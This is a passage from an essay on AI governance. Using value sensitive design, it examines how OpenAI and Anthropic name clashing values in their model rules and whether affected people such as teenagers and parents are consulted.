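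The experiment is limited as evidence about harms. Many of the value pairs don't involve two harms, such as one that set following a user's instructions against giving sound business advice. Language models wrote the scenarios and judged the answers, so the percentages partly reflect those models' tendencies. The requests may also be more contrived than ordinary ones. Both the models and the rules have changed since the experiment. Zhang and colleagues tested only OpenAI's rules because no other company had published such detailed ones, but at least one now has.

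In March 2026, OpenAI released its own set of tests, which *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents as a way to measure how well models follow the Model Spec. Such tests can find models that break clear rules, but they are less useful when the rules contradict each other, because there may be no correct answer to test for. When OpenAI published the new version of the Model Spec in October, it acknowledged that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the rules (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

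### Naming the clash and consulting the people affected

A designer using value sensitive design would ask whether these companies name the values that clash and whether the people affected had a say.

Altman names the clash most clearly in his statement. He identifies three values, ranks them for each group of users and admits that adults will lose some privacy, so anyone who disagrees knows what to object to. Anthropic names many values and acknowledges that they can conflict, but settles only a few of the conflicts. OpenAI's tiebreaker is the least transparent of the three because it applies when any two root rules conflict but doesn't identify which rules might. Someone who reads the rules on privacy and imminent harm separately could easily miss that together they may leave the friend without help.

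The companies have consulted the public, though they have mostly set the terms themselves. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave. It found that they largely agreed with its Model Spec, and it changed some rules where they didn't. With the 2026 version, it again asked the public where they disagreed with the balance it had struck. This goes further than most harm taxonomies, which rarely draw on views from outside the project about how to weigh the categories. But OpenAI decides which objections to adopt, and it has its own interest in the outcome, since the 2025 Model Spec lists protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its goals.

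Many people inside and outside Anthropic contributed to its constitution, as did several Claude models, but that doesn't amount to consulting the people whom Claude's choices affect. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, points out that Anthropic doesn't say who is in charge of changing the document or who has to approve the changes. He thinks it is too early to make amendments difficult, but without a stated procedure, outsiders can't tell how an objection would change a rule.

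For the teen rules, Altman mentions talking with experts but not with teenagers. Designers using value sensitive design would treat teenagers as direct stakeholders and interview them as well as their parents, since the alerts go to parents but are about teenagers. In the study of the camera above the plaza, men who watched the screen objected much less than men the camera might be filming. Parents and teenagers may differ in the same way about alerts, and teenagers could tell designers whether they would stop confiding in a chatbot that might report them.
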